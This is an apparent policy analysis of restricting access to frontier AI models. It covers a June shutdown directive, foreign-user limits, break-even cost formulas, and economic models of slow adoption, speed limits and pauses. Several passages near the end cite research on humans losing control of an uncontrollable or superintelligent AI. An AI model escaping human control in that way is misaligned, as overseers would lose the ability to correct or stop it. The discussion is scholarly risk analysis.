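The strongest case for selling widely is that users are hard to win back once they have built on somebody else's technology. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that American operating systems, cloud services and software became world standards because people everywhere wanted to use them. Countries that build on American AI would also tend to adopt American technical standards, buy related products and work with American researchers. Foreign customers provide revenue and feedback that help developers improve the next model. If Washington turns them away, Jamison expects them to buy from somebody else.

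The comparison with software is weaker than it looks. Computing capacity is scarce, so a foreign sale of AI may displace a domestic one. Many business contracts also stop developers from training on customers' data, which limits the feedback they get from users.

Dependence gives the seller influence partly because the seller could cut the buyer off, and buyers know this. But a government that uses the threat even once gives every foreign customer a reason to prepare an alternative, and the June directive had this effect on some of them.

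Supporters of tighter limits worry that sales help competitors catch up. Leicht, who regrets the trend, expects developers themselves to impose stricter identity checks and more political conditions on access, because distillation leaves them less time to earn back a model's cost. Running models in foreign data centres also risks theft, since many countries have not begun to secure their data centres. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping the weights at home and selling only hosted access, although competitors could still distil the model.

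Jamison accepts limits on adversarial governments and on clearly military abilities. He wrote that a Chinese model released in June might match Mythos at hacking and had reportedly been trained on Chinese chips. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2, probably the model he meant, was well behind the strongest American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro gave stronger support later in the year to his broader point that rivals were catching up.

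### How other countries responded after June

Several organisations outside the United States used the shutdown to promote their own models. Two days after the directive, Rio de Janeiro's city government released an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised that its Fugu Ultra model offered frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Even the American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to consider open-weight models to control their own fate.

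Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. That may be true of the advertising, but two days is too short to plan and train a model, so the directive probably changed how these organisations sold their models more than what they built.

The June directive cannot have caused the European and British plans for sovereign technology, because such plans take months to prepare, though it gave their supporters a vivid example. The European Commission had just announced a Technological Sovereignty Package when RUSI wrote about the directive. The package includes a strategy for open-source software and a proposed law to expand the computing infrastructure behind frontier AI. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". It is unclear whether Britain or the EU can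 match the American laboratories, which spend far more on chips.

European leaders also tried diplomacy. At the G7 summit in Evian in June they met President Trump and the heads of AI companies, including Amodei, but they did not discuss the directive and reached no firm agreement on access.

Leicht, writing before the directive, suggested a better bargain, in which an ally could offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of access to frontier models. A company that broke the contract would lose power to an expensive data centre. If Washington ordered a company to cut the ally off, the American technology industry would lobby against the order. The ally would gain some leverage without building a frontier model, though Washington might restrict access anyway if it feared a catastrophe.

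Countries with less money are more likely to build on existing models. Singapore's national AI programme uses Qwen, and so does K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates. RUSI reports that Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. On the marketplace OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026.

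Most of that growth happened before June, and low prices explain a lot of it. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to compare models, so its data is weak evidence of what banks or ministries choose. Still, these choices matter for Jamison's argument about standards, because a country that trains its engineers on Qwen and adapts it to its own languages will find it easier to adopt the next Qwen model than the next Claude model.

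China may not keep supplying such models. Jamison cites reports from July that Beijing was considering tighter limits on exports of its most advanced models, and he calls such limits a mistake that Washington should exploit. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so any limits had not stopped the strongest releases by then. If Beijing imposes limits, countries could keep the versions they have already downloaded but would miss later improvements. Some would return to American suppliers, while others would conclude that neither power is reliable. Attackers would also lose their best source of new models, so American restrictions would delay them for longer.

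China seems willing to forgo better technology to support its own chipmakers. After Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, even though it was better than the Chinese alternatives, because it wanted them to create demand for domestic chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser see American chip controls as a failure because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed while the controls were in force. That is weak evidence, since the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

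### Rivals, allies and foreign staff

Whether a limit on access helps the country that imposes it depends heavily on whom it covers. Limiting access for a rival country's laboratories can slow distillation, and the main loss is sales to that country. That loss is small if the rival already blocks the product, but the limit also encourages the rival to build its own models.

Limits on allied customers are much harder to justify. A German manufacturer or a Canadian bank is unlikely to train a competing frontier model, and shutting it out gives its government a reason to pay for a substitute. The United States made a similar mistake with its satellite export rules until 2014. The best argument for covering allies is that a Chinese laboratory can buy access through a company in a third country. Checking customers and watching for unusually large numbers of queries would prevent much of this without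 excluding all allied customers.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to distinguish between countries when restricting chip sales. It left 18 close allies largely unrestricted, capped sales to most other countries and kept existing bans on rivals such as China. The June directive did not distinguish between countries.

The directive also covered foreigners who work on AI in the United States, which could reduce the lead it was supposed to protect. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that such a ban locks out most of the leading laboratories' engineers, because up to 70% of their technical staff were born abroad. This overstates the effect, because many of these people are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the directive did not cover. But locking out a much smaller share would still matter. If a model doubles what each researcher can do and 30% of the researchers lose it, the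 laboratory loses 30% of the gain. Some of these researchers might also take jobs abroad and help the rivals that the restriction was meant to slow.

Ding considers keeping out Chinese students a similar mistake, since many of them stay and add to the supply of American AI engineers. He sees more value in domestic policies, such as training AI engineers at community colleges and giving smaller companies and universities better access to computing power.

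## How do the costs and gains compare in numbers?

A shutdown as short as June's costs so little that it would be worthwhile if it even slightly lowered the chance of a very large harm. An open-ended limit on foreign users could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly by slowing the spread of AI abroad. Both estimates rest partly on guesses, and nobody seems to have measured how much a restriction lowers the chance of harm, which is the most important input. But it is possible to calculate how large that reduction would have to be to justify the cost.

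### The formula

- static cost = yearly value of AI use × share of that value lost by falling back to the next-best model × share of users excluded × duration in years
- gain = cut in the probability of a harm × size of the harm
- *break-even probability* = (static cost + dynamic cost) ÷ size of the harm

The break-even probability is how much a restriction must reduce the chance of a harm for its expected benefit to equal its cost. Suppose AI is worth $500 billion a year to its users, the next-best model gives them 4% less value, and a restriction excludes everyone for half a year. The static cost is $500 billion × 0.04 × 1 × 0.5 = $10 billion. Before counting the dynamic cost, the restriction breaks even against a $1 trillion harm if it cuts the probability by one percentage point, say from 3% to 2%.

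A restriction that lasts twice as long costs twice as much, but it often prevents twice as much harm, because attackers also go without the model for longer. If each year of access would give attackers a 2% chance of causing the $1 trillion harm, withholding the model breaks even whether the restriction lasts six months or two years. Duration affects whether a restriction is worthwhile only if its yearly cost or the harm it prevents each year changes. For example, if attackers find a substitute, the restriction still costs users something but no longer prevents much harm.

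The security gain can also be negative. In Commey's model, a restriction may delay defenders more than attackers, and it then fails however little adoption is lost.

### What is AI use worth?

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026 for *What is Generative AI Worth?* They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each sum, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. Nguyen's web page of the same title updates the estimate to $183 billion for July.

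The choices were hypothetical, and 12% of respondents refused even $500, so the true average could be higher. The typical user would want about $11, much less than the average. The half of users who value AI least thus account for less than 5% of the total value, and excluding only them would sacrifice very little of it. The "share of users excluded" should therefore be a share of the value of AI use.

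The value of AI at work has to be estimated separately. In the second quarter of 2026, American workers reported that AI saved them 2.2% of all working hours, up from 1.6% in late 2024 (The FRED Blog, *Does generative AI save time at work?*). *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) used the same survey to estimate that the late 2024 savings raised productivity by 1.1%. At the same ratio, the 2026 savings would raise it by about 1.5%, or $450 billion a year in an economy of roughly $30 trillion.

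Adding the two estimates gives about $630 billion, but this counts some value twice, because nearly half of the people in the consumer survey also used AI for work. The $500 billion in the example is therefore plausible if workers' reports are accurate, but they may not be. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far. Workers may overestimate the time they save, or spend it on things that don't raise output.

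### How much of that value would users lose?

The 4% is close to Merali's estimate that tasks take 4.2% longer with a model six months older. But the input to the formula should be the share of AI's *value* that users lose. In the survey on The FRED Blog, about 63 of every 1,000 working hours involve AI, and AI saves 22 hours. If an older model adds 4.2% to those 63 hours, workers lose 2.6 hours, or 12% of what AI saves them.

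By contrast, Hua's study of the Fable 5 shutdown did not find a loss distinguishable from zero. A range of 0 to 12% is therefore reasonable for ordinary work, and 4% lies within it. Difficult tasks that only the best model can do could push the loss higher. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who used several AI tools did not value AI significantly more than people who used one, which they took as a hint that the average user can easily replace one tool with another.

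Other researchers face the same lack of data. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models AI suppliers that give some customers worse service, and its figures for the loss per user are "judgment-based rather than estimated".

Small differences in inputs can change the answer a lot. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and, separately, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs to forecast AI's effect on productivity, and got very different results (MIT Stone Center, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*).

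### How large is the harm?

The $1 trillion harm is an assumption. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so $1 trillion corresponds to about 100,000 deaths. Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million Americans (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). A pandemic that killed as many would cost about $13 trillion in lives alone. The table shows the break-even probability for different costs and harms.

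| Total cost of the restriction | Harm of $100 billion | Harm of $1 trillion | Harm of $13 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 percentage point | 0.1 points | 0.008 points |
| $10 billion | 10 points | 1 point | 0.08 points |
| $100 billion | 100 points | 10 points | 0.8 points |

In the bottom-left cell, the restriction breaks even only if it prevents a harm that was otherwise certain. In the right-hand column, even an expensive restriction breaks even if it slightly reduces the probability of harm.

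For common crimes, counting incidents makes more sense than asking how likely one is. A restriction that costs $10 billion pays for itself if it prevents 2,000 break-ins that would each have cost $5 million.

The formula also assumes that people care only about average losses. Most people pay more for home insurance than they expect to claim, because losing a house would ruin them. A government that feels the same way about a catastrophe would accept a restriction whose expected costs somewhat exceed its expected gains.

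### Static costs in three cases

The next table applies the formula to a 19-day shutdown, a three-month defender-first window and an open-ended limit on foreign users. Each row assumes that AI use is worth $500 billion a year to the people affected and that the next-best model gives them 4% less value.

The cost also depends on how much AI use the restriction would move to a weaker model. Ramp's data suggest that Fable 5 made up roughly 7% of token spending (11.4% of Anthropic's 60% share). The last column gives an upper limit because it assumes that everyone would otherwise have used the withheld model for everything.

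| Restriction | Duration | Static cost if 7% of use is affected | Static cost if all use is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 19 days | $0.07 billion | $1 billion |
| Defender-first window | 3 months | $0.35 billion | $5 billion |
| Limit on foreign users | Each year | $1.4 billion | $20 billion |

The first two rows count only American users because the surveys cover only the United States. The $500 billion for foreign users in the third row is a guess. If it is right, the first two costs should be doubled for a worldwide restriction.

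### A 19-day shutdown

At a cost of $70 million, the June shutdown would break even if it reduced the probability of a $1 trillion harm by about 1 in 14,000. The $70 million excludes Anthropic's lost sales of up to about $400 million.

The dynamic cost could easily be larger than both. If the shutdown made American firms cautious enough to lower the value of their AI use by 1% for one year, they would lose $5 billion, almost 70 times the static cost. The break-even cut would rise to half a percentage point. Ramp's purchase records suggest a smaller effect, but do not rule this one out.

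How expensive a short shutdown is therefore depends on the dynamic cost. If Anthropic was right about the reported bypass, the gain was close to zero and didn't justify any cost. If a complete bypass was likely to follow, the required 1-in-14,000 reduction would be easy to achieve.

### A three-month defender-first window

A three-month window of restricted access would cost up to $5 billion. At $5 billion, it would have to reduce the probability of a $1 trillion harm by half a percentage point to break even. The gain comes mostly from repairs, which stay in place after the window closes.

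The result depends most on how fast defenders make those repairs. With Commey's rate for attackers, a three-month window has a 57% chance of working if defenders take three months on average, and a 20% chance if they take a year. The window breaks even if the flaws have a 0.9% chance of causing the $1 trillion harm in the first case, or a 2.5% chance in the second. The patching record for open-source software looks more like the second case.

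Extending the window by three months gives a worse return, because it would cost another $5 billion but raise the chance of success only from 57% to 74%, even with fast defenders. It would be worthwhile only if the flaws carried at least about a 2.9% chance of causing the harm. This calculation leaves out any harm the delay itself prevents.

A developer can also lower the cost by withholding less. The public version of Fable 5 passed fewer than 5% of sessions to an older model. If those sessions were of average value, such a limit would have a static cost of at most $0.25 billion over three months, instead of $5 billion. The cost would be higher if they were unusually valuable.

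### An open-ended limit on foreign users

Suppose a government bars foreign users from every leading American model, leaving them about half a year behind. If the value of their AI use would otherwise grow by 20% a year from $500 billion, it would total about $4.5 trillion over the next five years. Losing 4% of that would cost about $180 billion. The 20% growth rate is a cautious guess, since the estimated value of AI to American consumers rose by 58% in the year to July 2026.

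A lasting limit could also slow that growth, because foreign firms would have less reason to build their work around AI. The table shows what happens if growth falls from 20% to 15% a year.

| Cost over five years | Growth stays at 20% | Growth falls to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Lost by using a weaker model | $180 billion | $155 billion |
| Lost because AI use grows more slowly | $0 | $590 billion |
| Total | $180 billion | $745 billion |
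| Break-even cut for a $1 trillion harm | 18 points | about 75 points |
| Break-even cut for a $13 trillion harm | 1.4 points | 5.7 points |

These totals are upper limits because they assume that all foreign AI use would otherwise run on the best models. Even so, the effect on growth matters more to the cost estimate than any other input. That effect would be much smaller if foreign firms could build on a rival's model that was nearly as good, or if they expected the restriction to end soon.

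It is hard to argue that the security gain matches these costs, because the limit covers every foreign accountant and engineer but prevents little once an open-weight model catches up. The government could repeat the delay with each new model, but each delay would again bring the cost of excluding users who pose no threat.

The U.S. government might reasonably count only the costs to the United States, such as lost sales and allies turning to other suppliers, and leave out foreign users' losses.

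### Adopting slowly while learning about the danger

The formula compares one restriction with no restriction. Economists have also asked how fast a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman gave the best-known answer in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023).

In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Nobody knows in advance, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If it happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage grows with the power of the technology. A sector should therefore switch when

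this year's gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss from being stuck

Almost nobody should switch at first, because the gain is small and the danger uncertain. Adoption should speed up later, as the gain grows and the fear fades. Acemoglu and Lensman's example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, a 50% chance that a sector gets stuck, and yearly damage of one to five times a sector's output. The best path to full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

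A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large, according to the published 2024 version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper. Faster improvement also makes the possible damage grow faster, while most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of them.

These results depend heavily on how hard it is to go back. The table keeps their formula and the 2.6% growth rate and changes only the chance of being stuck.

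| Years from now | Sectors that should have switched if half would get stuck | If one in twenty would get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 45% |
| 15 | 0% | 98% |
| 30 | 29% | 100% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% |

A hosted model looks more like the right-hand column, since Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours. Published weights are closer to the left-hand column. The argument for slow adoption is therefore much stronger for open-weight releases than for hosted access, although a firm that has rebuilt its work around a hosted model may also find it hard to go back.

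Of the models discussed here, this one comes closest to access restrictions because it limits use while letting development continue. But it assumes that the government can restrict everyone's use, whereas attackers can turn to open-weight models. It also assumes that the damage comes from the sectors that adopt the technology. Keeping Fable 5 from an insurer doesn't reduce hacking unless the same rule also keeps it from hackers.

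One of their proposals, a "regulatory sandbox", fits AI models better. The government bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and lets low-risk sectors choose freely. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that when firms bear only part of the damage they cause, some sandbox is always better than leaving them alone. Filters that block hacking and biology requests but allow other uses work similarly, although they sort by type of request, not by sector, and usually have no end date.

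### Growth and the risk of extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones considered a starker choice, in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. How much risk people should accept depends largely on how quickly extra income stops making them better off. Someone who is already comfortable gains little from becoming ten times richer and has a lot to lose by dying. Jones also found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI helps people live longer, because they would then gain extra years of life as well as money.

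Access restrictions rarely involve a choice this extreme, because users keep the next-best model and most of the growth. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds the possibility of economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. By the same reasoning, the better the next-best model is, the less risk people should accept to get the best one.

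In his 2025 paper, Jones assumed that AI will go ahead and asked how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than US GDP per person, which is about $85,000 a year. The country should not necessarily spend this much, because the spending might not work. His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's national income would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade.

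In Jones's equations, optimal spending falls quickly as the risk falls. It is 8.3% of income at a 0.5% risk and zero below roughly 0.25%, because the first dollar would buy too little safety. Shulman and Thornley also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without giving special weight to future generations.

By these standards, access restrictions look cheap. Even 1% of American national income is about $300 billion a year, far more than the static cost of any case above. But Jones's figure is a budget for whatever reduces the risk most, so restrictions compete with vaccines, software repairs and safety research for the same money.

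Jones also distinguishes the danger of people misusing AI from the danger of a superintelligent AI that nobody can control. Limiting who can use a model may reduce misuse, but it does little to prevent an uncontrollable AI, because the developer still has the model and can use it to build a more powerful one.

### Speed limits, pauses and who pays for safety

Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that people learn about dangers simply by waiting. But some problems appear only when many people use a technology, so slowing its use also slows learning about them. According to the literature review in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Joshua Gans showed in 2025 that learning from use generally favours faster adoption.

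*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and the firm may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. The paper proves that the best protection against the worst case is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Among rules that protect equally well against the worst case, it is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

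Their model covers deployment as well as development, so the cap could apply to the number of customers. Anthropic did something similar when it expanded Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to about 200, although it set its own pace. Two assumptions in their model fit hosted AI models badly. The first is that a technology's scale can never shrink, but Fable 5 went from public launch to no users in three days. The second is that there is only one firm, so no rival can release an equally dangerous AI model while that firm waits.

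Gan's paper is about a different danger, that humans lose control of AI during a short period of very rapid progress. In its model, a laboratory divides its computing power among building stronger models, safety research and serving customers. In the baseline, customers give up services worth about two months of normal use so that the laboratory can move that computing power to safety research, mostly early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. These figures depend on judgements about risk, and Gan does not present them as forecasts.

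Gan measures part of the cost by what customers lose, much as the static cost does. But customers in Gan's model lose computing capacity, while an access restriction withholds a particular AI model. In Gan's model, turning customers away improves safety only if the developer spends the freed capacity on safety research. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, the directive did not require the company to use the freed capacity that way, and it could have served its older models or trained new ones instead.

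In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan finds that whether pausing development reduces risk depends on when the pause begins. During a pause, the laboratory still has its current model, which remains dangerous, and its stock of computing power keeps growing. Afterwards it catches up quickly and spends less time at each later, more dangerous stage. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the total risk because the early model is fairly safe. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk because the laboratory spends the year with a much more dangerous model.

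Restricting access to a model does not stop the laboratory from developing the next one, so customers could wait months for a model while the laboratory used it to build its successor. This avoids a sudden catch-up after a pause, but it also gives the laboratory no extra time to make the next model safe. It could even shorten that time if the laboratory used the computing power freed by serving fewer customers to speed up its research.
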